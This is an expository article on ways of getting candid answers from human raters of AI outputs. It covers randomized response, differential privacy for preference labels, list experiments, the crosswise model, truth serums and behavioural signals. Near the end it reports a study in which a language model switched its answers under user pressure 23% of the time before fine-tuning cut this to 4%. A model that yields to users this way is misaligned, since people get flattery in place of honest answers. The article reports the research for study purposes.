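Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If 5% of people have a trait and 10% of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 9.5%, nearly double the true figure, even though nobody has become more honest. Random answers could therefore explain part of the gains on sensitive topics, since very embarrassing behaviour is often rare. The six studies with known answers don't have this problem, because everyone in them had the trait and random answers made randomized response look worse.

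### A vote in Mississippi

In 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted against it. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), used this vote to test several ways of asking sensitive questions. They telephoned people listed in state records as having voted, in 19 counties where opposition was unexpectedly strong. Across those counties, 65.3% had voted "no".

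When interviewers asked directly, 30.5% of respondents said they had voted "no", or 40% of those who named a vote. For randomized response, each person tossed a coin in private and said "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Heads alone should make half of the people say "yes", but 68.5% of those who answered did, which implies that 37% had voted for the amendment and 63% against, very close to the official result. Fewer people declined to answer than with the direct question (13% compared with 19%).

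It is a striking success, but the coin can't have worked quite as the theory describes. The embarrassing vote was "no", and under the coin rule people could only be required to say "yes", so anyone who said "no" revealed that they hadn't voted for the amendment. Perhaps the ritual of the coin, or the interviewer's talk of keeping answers secret, reassured people who hadn't worked out what their answer would reveal.

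Confusion may also explain some of the improvement over the direct question. In a practice round, respondents used the coin to say whether they had voted at all. All of them had, so all of them should have said "yes", but about 8% said "no". If the same share said "no" to the main question regardless of the coin and their vote, the estimate of opposition from the other answers would be only 51%, and about half of the improvement would disappear. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that counties with more such errors did not have higher estimates of opposition, but with 943 people spread over 19 counties, their check could easily have missed a connection.

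### Innocent people who refuse to say "yes"

*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing that the method can backfire. Its estimates were often lower than those from direct questions, often less accurate, and sometimes negative.

Randomized response can give a negative estimate of the share of wrongdoers if some people won't say "yes" when the coin tells them to. Suppose a coin tells half of a group to say "yes" to "Have you ever stolen from your employer?" and the other half to answer truthfully, and nobody in the group has stolen. Then 50% should say "yes", for an estimate of zero. If a fifth of those told to say "yes" can't bring themselves to do it, only 40% of the group says "yes", and the estimate is (0.40 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −20%.

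John and colleagues traced the problem to a fear that others will mistake an innocent "yes" for a confession. The paradox disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers presented it that way. A small change to the procedure, meant to ease this fear, reduced the problem.

This may explain why the Mississippi study went so well. People whose answer was set by the coin toss had to give the respectable one, so nobody had to say something embarrassing that wasn't true. A developer who wants raters to toss their own coins could do the same, for example by having heads mean "say you prefer the refusal". But a rater who then says she prefers the joke reveals her real preference.

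### Who should operate the device?

A respondent who tosses her own coin can ignore the result. Chassang and Zehnder analyse this problem in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* for employees who fear retaliation if they report something. In their theory, randomized response is no better than a direct question, because an employee who would hide the truth when asked directly can also give the safe answer whatever the coin shows, and nobody can catch her.

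Their theory favours what they call hard garbling, in which something outside the respondent's control distorts the answers. For example, software might turn some "no complaint" answers into complaints. Managers know this, so they can't treat a recorded complaint as proof that the employee made one. An employee can't undo this protection by answering "no complaint" to be safe, because the software might still record a complaint under her name.

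People may be more cooperative than this theory assumes. In the laboratory experiment in *Eliciting private information with noise*, randomized response made people more truthful, even when the truth made others think worse of them. The paper's own theory allows for this outcome, but also for many others in which people lie. So whether the method works may depend on what respondents expect other people to do.

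### Flipping labels in software

Warner pointed out that his spinner is mathematically equivalent to having each person tell the truth with probability p and state the opposite otherwise. Software can apply the same rule to a preference label. If the rater clicks on output B, the software stores B with probability p and A with probability 1 − p.

Computer scientists describe the protection with a number, ε (epsilon). In Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, a labelling system satisfies local label differential privacy if, for any recorded label z and any two true labels y and y′,

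$$P(\text{recorded } z \mid \text{true } y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{recorded } z \mid \text{true } y')$$

"Local" means that the noise enters before the developer sees the label. With two options, the software meets this condition exactly when

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

If p is 0.75, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, so any recorded label is at most three times as likely under one true preference as under the other. A smaller ε gives more protection, and when ε is zero, both labels are equally likely whatever the rater prefers.

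If the developer trains on flipped labels as if they were genuine, the reward model will underestimate the strength of every preference. Suppose 62% of raters prefer B. With a p of 0.75, the recorded share is 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.25 = 56%, and the reward gap is 0.24 instead of 0.49. The developer can correct for this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. It can't correct individual labels because it doesn't know which ones the software flipped.

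Let ℓ(B) be the usual loss when the label is B, which is −ln P(B), where P(B) is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers B. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with a corrected loss. When the recorded label is B, this is

$$\tilde{\ell}(B) = p\,\ell(B) - (1-p)\,\ell(A)$$

The subtraction compensates for the chance that the rater really chose A. If she chose B, the software records B three times in four and A once in four, so the average penalty is

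$$0.75\,[0.75\,\ell(B) - 0.25\,\ell(A)] + 0.25\,[0.75\,\ell(A) - 0.25\,\ell(B)] = 0.5\,\ell(B)$$

The terms in ℓ(A) cancel, leaving the ordinary loss multiplied by 2p − 1. On average, training therefore moves the reward model in the same direction as the true labels would, but the signal is weaker and noisier.

A more obvious approach is to have the model predict the recorded labels, flips included, and fit it in the usual way. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove an error bound for that approach only when ε is fairly large, so they designed the corrected loss, which works for any ε above zero.

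Their bounds have the same form as Warner's variance. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of d known features, the error after n labels grows in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = \frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of any method with the same protection. This bound grows in nearly the same way, so a better algorithm can't avoid most of the error that the protection adds. These results concern a much simpler reward model than developers use, and the paper tested them only on simulated labels.

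### What the noise does to a real model

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, describe the noise as reducing the effective sample size, so that n noisy labels carry about as much information as (2p − 1)²n ordinary ones. Warner's formula gives exactly this factor when opinion is evenly split.

They tried it on a one-billion-parameter language model, using 38,821 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. The third column below gives the result of their formula for that number of comparisons, and the last column shows how the trained model did on a separate set of test comparisons.

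| ε | Share of labels flipped | Equivalent ordinary labels | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | about 100 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2.0 | 11.9% | about 22,500 | 60.7% |

Before any training on preferences, the model's win rate was 53.8%. The test set had about 2,300 comparisons, so the win rates in the first two rows could differ from that baseline by chance. Only the weakest protection produced a clear improvement.

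Conventional training without noise reached 70.4%. The noise may not explain the whole difference, because the training methods also differed. A fairer comparison would run the same method on unflipped labels.

### Why protection weakens with every label

The guarantee covers one label, but paid raters give hundreds. Suppose Ana judges 20 pairs that each offer a joke about immigrants and a refusal, and she prefers the joke every time. With a p of 0.75, the software will record about 15 votes for the joke from Ana and about five from a rater who always prefers the refusal. A team leader can tell the two raters apart about 99% of the time by counting the labels.

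In the formal accounting, the ε values add up, so 20 labels at 1.1 each total 22. To protect everything a rater reveals over m labels, the software must give each label only ε/m. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this split, the error grows with the square root of m when each rater contributes many labels, so asking the same people for more labels makes the reward model worse.

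A total ε of 1.1 for Ana's 20 labels would require the software to flip 48.6% of them. By the formula from Wu and colleagues, all 20 together would be worth 0.015 of an ordinary label. A single label with the full ε of 1.1 would be worth 0.25, about 17 times as much. A developer who wants strong protection of this kind should ask many people one question each, which is the opposite of how rating work is usually organised.

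Label flipping also undermines the usual quality checks. A rater who never makes a mistake will fail about a quarter of the comparisons with known answers. If the software flips each label independently, a rater who gives the same answer to a repeated pair will have matching labels recorded only 62.5% of the time. With enough checks, the developer could tell careful raters from careless ones, but would also learn more about each rater.

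Zhang and colleagues collect the true labels instead of flipping some of them, average each rater's influence on the training, discard outliers and add noise to the result. They tested this method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each contributed 50 comparisons. At an ε of 8, one model beat its untrained version 63% of the time. At an ε of 3, it won only 39% of the time, so the training had made it worse. Even an ε of 8 is a weak privacy guarantee, since e⁸ is almost 3,000.

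This approach loses less accuracy because it adds noise once per training step rather than once per label. But the developer holds every true answer, so the method protects raters from outsiders who study the finished model but doesn't help a rater who fears the developer or her own team leader.

### Private answers and honest answers

Survey researchers remedy reactivity by adding randomness to responses so that people will answer honestly. The machine-learning papers use the same mathematics, but not as a remedy for reactivity. They add noise to answers already assumed to be honest, so that nobody can extract those answers later.

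*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) illustrates the difference. It uses data from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics, gender and other sensitive matters. The researchers rewrote 94 of the survey's questions in 20 ways each and trained language models to predict a group's median answer. They applied randomized response to this median. When a question had four options, the software kept the median with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 3) and otherwise picked one of the other three options at random.

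Qi and colleagues find that randomized response did better than two other privacy methods. Its best result had an average error of 8.9% of the answer scale, slightly below the 9.2% without noise. But that result used an ε of 16, at which the software would be expected to change fewer than one label in a thousand repetitions of the whole experiment, so it was in effect ordinary training. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that results with a large ε should converge with those without noise, and that they ran each experiment only once.

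A second test, on a dataset of public opinion in different countries, shows more of the trade-off. The similarity between the model's answers and people's was 0.69 before training and 0.84 after ordinary training. With randomized response, it was 0.75 at an ε of 1, where the software changes about half of all four-option labels. At an ε of 5, the software changes only 2% of them, and the similarity was again 0.84. A guarantee covering all of a respondent's answers to n questions would require multiplying ε by n. Qi and colleagues leave protection at that level to future work.

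This noise was added long after the respondents had answered, so it could not have made them more candid. If some had given respectable answers to impress an interviewer, the models learned those answers. The corrected loss doesn't remove this bias. Suppose raters are evenly split between the joke and the refusal, but some hide their liking for the joke, so 60% of the answers favor the refusal. Even if the software flips a quarter of the labels and the developer corrects perfectly for the flips, the estimate will still be 60%.

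No one appears to have published a test of whether people who rate AI outputs become more candid when they know that software will flip some of their labels. The work by Chowdhury, Wu, Zhang, Qi and their colleagues used simulated labels or existing datasets, so no rater could react to the protection.

### The motives it could change

Randomized response might help raters who fear exposure. Ana's team leader could no longer treat one label as proof of what she thinks. But she would still have a reason to hide her opinion. With a p of 0.75, clicking on the refusal instead of the joke lowers the chance that the record shows the joke from 75% to 25%. Without flipping, it would lower that chance from 100% to zero, so flipping makes playing safe half as effective but doesn't make it useless.

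Randomized response can't help Ruth, who sincerely talks herself out of her first reaction to the joke. It also doesn't change much for a rater who has guessed that the company wants a friendly assistant and chooses praise to be useful. She isn't hiding anything, and her choice still moves the estimate toward what she thinks the company wants. The same is true of a user who rates a chatbot generously out of politeness.

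Raters who want to steer the model also keep their influence. If a user always picks the shorter answer to teach the chatbot to be brief, the software will reverse some of her choices. But the developer designs the corrected loss to preserve the average effect of each choice despite the reversals, so a successful correction restores the effect of her strategy along with that of everyone else's honest opinions.

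### Would raters understand it and trust it?

Rules that involve chance are hard to follow. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues note that respondents have to understand the device as well as the question, which gives them new ways to make mistakes or cheat. They cite research in which people who understood the method trusted it more and cooperated better, but few of the studies they reviewed reported how well participants understood it.

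When software does the randomizing, raters don't have to follow the rules themselves, but they need a different kind of trust. Someone who tosses a coin in private can see that nobody else knows how it landed, while a rater who clicks a button has to take the developer's word that the software flips some labels and keeps no copy of the originals. A rater who doubts a promise of anonymity may doubt this one too. The developer could run the flipping on the rater's own computer and let outside experts inspect the code, though most raters would then have to trust the experts.

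Raters may also object to the flips. Someone who finds racist jokes repugnant might be upset to learn that, one time in four, the company's records will show her choosing one. This resembles the fear that John and colleagues found among innocent respondents. She can't override the software, but she can skip the item or quit.

A developer could find out by randomly assigning raters to either an ordinary promise of anonymity or software that flips a quarter of their labels, and truthfully explaining to each group its arrangement. Both groups would judge the same sensitive pair. If the corrected share who prefer the joke is higher with flipping, the protection has probably made some raters more candid. A second pair with an obvious factual error would show whether flipping also makes them careless. The experiment would need about 3,900 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting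 a shift from 50% to 55%, compared with about 1,560 if the software flipped nothing.

Afterwards, the developer should ask raters what they think a colleague could learn from their recorded labels. A rater who believes the record shows exactly what she clicked had no reason to feel protected, so her labels provide little evidence of how well flipping works for people who understand it.

### A better use for the spinner

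Randomized response is better suited to a question about the raters themselves, such as "Did you use a chatbot to make any of these ratings?" The developer needs only a percentage, each rater answers once, and a rater who honestly answers "yes" could lose her job. In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants admitted to using language models.

Suppose a direct question to 2,000 raters also gives 34%, and the developer puts the same question to another 2,000 with a p of 0.75. The second estimate would have a margin of error of about four points, so it would easily reveal whether the direct question had understated the figure by ten points. A rise of three points would mean little, even in a much larger sample, because confused raters could produce it. If a fifth of the raters ignored the spinner and answered at random, the estimate would go from 34% to 37% with no additional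 confessions. Including a question whose true answer the developer knows, as the Mississippi researchers did, helps to show how many raters are confused. Some newer techniques, such as the crosswise model and list experiments, hide individual answers without a coin or spinner.

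## List questions, questions about others and rewards for honesty

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total, so nobody has to toss a coin. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of its raters have used a chatbot to make their ratings. It randomly divides them into two groups. Each rater in the first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I took a break today" and "I worked on a laptop", and reports how many are true of her, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus "I used a chatbot to make some of my ratings."

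If the average count is 2.1 for the short list and 2.4 for the long one, the extra statement accounts for the difference:

$$\hat{\pi} = 2.4 - 2.1 = 0.3$$

An estimated 30% of raters have therefore used a chatbot, although the developer can't tell which ones.

The counts also vary for reasons unrelated to chatbots, which makes the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 raters per list and typical harmless statements, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 38%. If 30% of all 2,000 raters said "yes" to a direct question, the interval would be 28% to 32%. Blair, Coppock and Moor calculate in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) that a list experiment typically has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of asking 2,000 people directly.

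They illustrate the method with a survey of Kenyans after the 2007 election. The counts they reproduce imply that 20% of respondents received money from a party or politician, and that 23% voted for someone because of such money. The true second percentage can't be higher than the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of about ten points.

The method assumes that people count the sensitive statement truthfully and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. It also fails to protect a rater if all five statements are true of her, because her answer of "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Like randomized response, it can't help Ruth, who hides her liking for the joke about immigrants even from herself.

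### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues also compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases where researchers had predicted the direction of the bias. Direct questions gave figures 3.5 points lower on average where the researchers expected people to hide something (according to the paper's later *Errata*), and about 12 points higher where they expected people to exaggerate. The gap was among the largest, at 14 points, for support for authoritarian regimes, a topic on which respondents may fear punishment as well as embarrassment.

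For prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, the average gap was close to zero, which surprised the researchers. People may admit such views when asked directly. If so, raters may hide less about offensive jokes than a developer would expect. But the lists may also have given people too little cover to change their answers. List experiments are so noisy that one with 1,000 respondents would often miss a bias smaller than 16 points.

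A developer that only wants the most accurate percentage should use a list when it expects direct answers to be heavily biased. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata*, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if that bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. By that standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were too small. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement in only one, roughly halves the variance.

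Lists become very expensive when the question is about AI outputs. The developer could show one group of raters four pairs of outputs on harmless topics and ask in how many pairs they prefer the output on the left. The other group would see the same four pairs plus a fifth, with the joke on the left and a refusal on the right. To match 2,000 direct labels on the fifth pair, the developer would need 28,000 raters making 126,000 comparisons in total.

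### One answer to two questions

In the crosswise model, a rater reads two statements, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March" and "I used a chatbot to make some of my ratings." She replies "the same" if both are true or both are false, and "different" if only one is true. The developer doesn't know when the rater's mother was born, so neither reply reveals whether she used a chatbot.

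About a quarter of mothers were born in those three months. If π is the share of raters who used a chatbot, the share λ who reply "the same" is

$$\lambda = 0.25\,\pi + 0.75\,(1-\pi), \quad \text{so} \quad \hat{\pi} = \frac{0.75 - \lambda}{0.5}$$

If 60% reply "the same", the estimate is 30%. The formula is Warner's, with a birthday in place of the spinner, so the loss of precision is the same. The advantage is that neither reply looks like a confession. Raters who haven't used a chatbot never have to say "yes" to something shameful, and those who have used one have no obviously safe reply. The calculation assumes that the birthday is unrelated to chatbot use and that everyone follows the instructions.

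*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) compared people's reports of cheating in dice games with their actual cheating. The crosswise model reduced false denials, but it also made honest players look like cheats, and overall it was no more accurate than a direct question. Higher estimates from the crosswise model are therefore not necessarily a sign of greater honesty, as researchers often assumed.

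Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a blind spot in sensitive question research*, showed that researchers can detect this problem without knowing what each person has done, by asking about a trait that almost nobody has. Any sizeable estimate must then consist of false positives. The most widely used version of the crosswise model failed this test. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, used traits that nobody in the surveyed population had, and the crosswise model still gave estimates of up to 15%. List questions did better, with estimates that averaged close to zero.

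Careless answers can explain such results, as they can with Warner's spinner. Random replies from 30% of respondents would be enough to produce the 15%. Confusion could have a similar effect, so Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch tested more detailed instructions and comprehension checks. These are of little use with people who click through without reading.

Atsusaka and Stevenson (2021) proposed a statistical correction that uses a second crosswise question about a trait with a known frequency. Suppose the estimate is 30% for chatbot use and 8% for a trait that no rater has. The 8% implies that 16% of raters reply at random, and the corrected estimate is

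$$\frac{0.30 - 0.08}{1 - 0.16} = 0.26$$

The correction works only if people are equally careless on both questions, and the second question adds noise of its own.

### What would other raters prefer?

A developer can also ask Ana which output most raters would prefer. She can then name the joke without admitting that she likes it. The developer hopes she will judge other people's reactions by her own, which psychologists call projection.

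Her guess also depends on what she believes about other raters, and the developer sees only the mixture. Suppose each rater guesses the share of raters who prefer the joke, and gives her own preference a weight of 0.3 and her beliefs about others a weight of 0.7. If 30% of raters prefer the joke but they believe on average that 60% of others do, the average guess is

$$0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 51\%$$

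The average guess would also be 51% if 58% preferred the joke and raters believed that 48% of others did. The developer can't tell these cases apart and doesn't know the weights. The same problem affects the survey in which students reported far more AI use among their peers than in themselves.

Raters may also base their beliefs about others on answers that those people have edited. If every rater who likes the joke publicly chooses the refusal, Ana sees only colleagues who seem to prefer refusals. She will then sincerely report that most raters prefer them, and answers to the indirect question will have the same bias it was meant to avoid.

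Unlike a list question, a question about others produces an answer for each pair of outputs. If the developer wants to predict which output will satisfy users, raters' knowledge of other people could help. But suppose 60% of raters prefer output B, and everyone guesses this correctly. If the developer asks which output most raters prefer, all of them will name B, and the reward model will learn from a unanimous vote instead of a 60–40 split, which implies a reward gap of 0.41. Asking raters to guess the percentage who prefer B avoids this problem.

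### A fake lie detector and a real check

In the bogus pipeline method (Jones and Sigall, 1971), researchers attach electrodes to a participant and tell her that a machine can read her true attitudes. To convince her, they first have the machine "detect" opinions that she gave on an earlier questionnaire, which they have secretly copied. They then ask her to predict what the machine will show about a sensitive topic. If she believes in the machine, she has little reason to lie, because she expects it to reveal her true attitude anyway.

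Roese and Jamieson (1993) pooled 31 studies and found that people gave less socially desirable answers when they believed a machine could detect lies. This is consistent with greater honesty, although a nervous participant might also admit to more than is true.

A developer could copy this by telling raters that software detects insincere ratings from their mouse movements. But it would be lying to people whose cooperation it needs for months and who can talk to each other on internet forums. Once they found out, they would have good reason to doubt its promises of anonymity too. The lie would also not protect Ana from her team leader, and it would push her to reveal her opinion by making her feel more closely watched.

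Researchers can truthfully tell raters that some of their answers will be checked. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, hid questions with known answers among ordinary comparisons of AI outputs and paid a bonus to annotators who did well on them. They recommend questions that look just like the rest of the work and have a very certain answer. In experiments on the platform Prolific, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, which instruct people to pick a particular option.

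*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proposes giving more weight to workers whose reports later prove accurate. In its main example, people judge two AI-written accounts of traffic on a route, and road sensors later show which account was right. Hao and Duan prove that, under this weighting, workers who want influence do best by reporting honestly.

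Neither approach can show whether a rater truly prefers a joke to a refusal. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference labels usually have no true answer, because people can legitimately disagree. In its model, a rater either reports her preference or saves effort by labelling at random. A bonus can persuade a rater who labels at random to read more carefully, but Ana already reads carefully and hides what she thinks.

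### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Her score is

$$u = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here k is the answer she gives, x̄ is the share of people who give an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is her own prediction. The first term, the information score, is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, the sum, is a prediction score that is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise, so she does best by predicting as accurately as she can.

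Suppose raters think it equally likely that 50% or only 10% of all raters prefer the joke. Each rater's own preference is a small piece of evidence about which is true. Someone who likes the joke should put the chance of the 50% case at five in six, and expect 43% of raters to prefer the joke. Someone who prefers the refusal should expect 24%. If everyone answers honestly, the information scores are:

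| True share who prefer the joke | Geometric mean of predictions for the joke | Score for choosing the joke | Score for choosing the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| 10% | 26% | −0.95 | 0.20 |

Raters with either preference expect a higher average score if they answer honestly. Ana likes the joke, so she expects an average of 0.20 for saying so and −0.19 for choosing the refusal. A rater who prefers the refusal expects 0.03 for saying so and −0.45 for choosing the joke.

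This result depends on what raters believe. Suppose Ana is certain that only 10% of raters share her taste. She now expects −0.95 for an honest answer and 0.20 for a false one, so the same rule rewards her for lying. Prelec's proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them rationally. The proof also requires a large group in which the others are honest.

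*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) makes a similar point about peer prediction, the wider family of methods that score each answer against other people's. It calls the assumption that participants share starting beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It also proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can compensate when their beliefs differ.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the payment has to outweigh Ana's reason for hiding her opinion. If each point is worth a dollar, honesty earns her about 39 cents more than choosing the refusal. She may give up the 39 cents to keep her team leader from seeing that she likes the joke. A truth serum also can't correct a judgement that a cue has already shaped, since it rewards raters for reporting what they sincerely think.

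### Bonuses that undo the incentive

Researchers have used the truth serum with people who judge AI systems, though not to train a reward model. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment on what people consider fair in risk-scoring algorithms. The researchers paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants with the highest truth-serum scores.

A prize for the top tenth may undermine the incentive to be honest, however. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, explain that most such methods make honesty the best way to earn a high average score. People who need to pass a threshold may do better by gambling. For example, the peer truth serum, a simpler method, pays two raters more for agreeing on a rare answer than on a common one. A rater who always gives the rare answer lowers her average but has a better chance of the maximum payment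 on any question.

Their simplest remedy is a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a higher score gives a rater a better chance of winning. A rater then has the best chance of winning if she answers honestly, but her payment depends so much on luck that it reflects the quality of her answers less well.

Most truth serums are also too complex to explain easily to participants, which makes them difficult to test, according to a review by Lehmann (2024). A rater who doesn't understand the logarithms in the scoring rule has to trust the developer's claim that honest answers are rewarded.

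Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoided that difficulty by applying the truth serum to a language model. The model answered each true-or-false question several times and predicted what its other answers would be, and training rewarded answers that scored highly. The share of answers the model switched under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%.

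The experiment involved no human raters, and its results cast some doubt on the theory. The peer truth serum worked too, but two other methods that also make honesty an equilibrium did not. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rare answers, rather than the incentive for honesty, caused the improvement.

### Scoring one comparison against two others

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for paired comparisons. Suppose Ana compares outputs A and B, Ben compares C with B, and Carla compares C with A. If A really is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A.

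When Ana chooses A, she therefore earns two points if Ben prefers C to B and Carla prefers A to C. She loses two points if both choose the other way, and gets nothing otherwise. Under the paper's assumptions, honesty is her best choice if Ben and Carla are honest. Raters don't have to predict anything, and each needs to judge only one pair.

The paper tests the rule on existing data, in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. With their real rankings, more than 75% would have earned a positive payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But nobody was working for these payments, so the test can't show whether the rule makes people more honest. The researchers also chose people of similar age and background, because the theory requires raters to have similar tastes. They warn that the rule may fail where opinions are polarised, as opinions about immigration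 jokes are likely to be.

A cue that all raters notice causes a different problem. Suppose everyone picks the output with more praise. Their choices are perfectly consistent, and they earn an average of 0.67 points per comparison. If they all tried to judge usefulness and each made the wrong choice 20% of the time, they would average 0.24. They would therefore earn more points by following the cue, with less effort.

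In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show that peer prediction can't avoid this weakness when people can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe. They recommend comparing some answers with those of trusted evaluators and paying a flat rate for the rest, which gives stronger incentives with fewer checks than many peer-prediction methods need. For matters of taste, though, raters earn more by predicting the evaluators' opinions, which is the same problem that quality checks have.

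### Percentages are not labels

A reward model learns from labels attached to particular outputs. Peer prediction and questions about others give the developer an answer for each pair of outputs, but a list experiment or the crosswise model gives only the percentage of a group who hold some view. The developer could estimate a percentage for every pair, but that would take far more answers. With the birthday question, an estimate accurate to within five percentage points takes about 1,540 answers if raters are evenly split, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs would need more than 15 million.

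The crosswise model could in theory get around this. Each reply is mathematically a label flipped at random with a known probability, so a developer could train a reward model on the replies using the corrected loss for flipped labels. But the developer would need a new harmless question for every comparison. If Ana answered twenty comparisons with the same birthday question, her mother's birthday would reverse either all her answers or none, and anyone who learned the date could work out every preference she had tried to hide.

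A percentage can still show that a group of labels is wrong. If 10% of raters choose the joke when the developer asks directly and a well-tested crosswise question gives an estimate of 25%, the direct labels probably understate how many people like such jokes. The developer would know roughly how many labels to distrust, but not which ones.

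## Unobtrusive measures: learning from what users do

List experiments and truth serums change how a developer asks a question, but people still know they are answering one. Unobtrusive measures rely on traces, records or ordinary behaviour, so nobody has to answer anything. Midjourney, for example, trains on the picture a user selects.

*Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell and colleagues, 1966) made the classic case for this kind of evidence. In one of its examples, staff at a Chicago museum had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. The exhibit was evidently popular, and visitors had not changed their behaviour to please a researcher. In another, an investigator estimated how much whisky people drank in an officially dry town by counting the empty bottles in their rubbish.

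The tiles and bottles are physical traces. Webb and colleagues also discuss archives, such as sales and voting records, and simple observation, such as noting where people sit. None of these depends on what people choose to tell a researcher, but all have their own errors. Visitors who stand still and shuffle their feet also wear out tiles, so the wear near the chicks may come from a few people who stayed a long time rather than from many visitors. Archives contain only what someone chose to record and keep.

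Webb and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to combine measures with different weaknesses, and to keep using interviews as one of them. Two measures with the same weakness can agree and both be wrong. But if visitors say they liked the chicks and the floor near the exhibit is also worn, a wish to flatter the museum can't explain both.

### What a user's actions might mean

A chatbot's software can log nearly everything a user does. The text she keeps is a trace, her visit history is an archive, and researchers can observe her behaviour during a conversation. Each action has at least one innocent explanation besides the one researchers might infer from it.

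| What the user does | Kind of measure | What it might indicate | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | Trace | It was good enough to use | She wants a colleague to check it |
| Edits the answer | Trace | The parts she changed were wrong | She is adding details the chatbot couldn't know |
| Regenerates it | Observation | The first answer disappointed her | She wants several ideas to choose from |
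| Abandons the conversation | Observation | She gave up | She got what she needed |
| Rephrases her request | Observation | The chatbot misunderstood | The answer helped her see what to ask |
| Returns the next day | Archive | The chatbot was useful | Habit, or yesterday's answer didn't work |
| Comments on the answer | Observation | She is pleased or annoyed | She is being polite, or she is mistaken |

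Developers sometimes resolve these ambiguities by assigning an action a fixed meaning. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that looks for dissatisfied users of AI agents. The system gives an abruptly ended session full weight, the same as a thumbs down, although people also leave abruptly when they have their answer. Inaction is just as hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy the response.

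Combining several signals can narrow down what a behavior means. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) predicts satisfaction with AI summaries in search results from how long people view the summary, which documents they open and what they search for next. Someone who looks at a summary for a long time may be absorbed or confused, but if they then reword the same search, confusion becomes more likely.

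Such signals are appealing because they are plentiful. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Tencent and a Hong Kong university, analysed 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. The sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones and 756 cases where the user replied too quickly to have read the answer properly. Users clicked "dislike" only 65 times. Including complaints and dismissals, there were about 250 times as many negative behavioural signals as dislikes.

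Simple rules picked out the candidates and an AI model checked them, so the counts depend on what the researchers treated as dissatisfaction. A user who asks for a birthday poem twice may want a second poem without being dissatisfied with the first. Context can make an action easier to interpret, since leaving just after a complaint is much better evidence of dissatisfaction than leaving without one. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant's next reply, which Hong and colleagues attribute to its poor attempts to recover.

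### Feedback inside ordinary conversations

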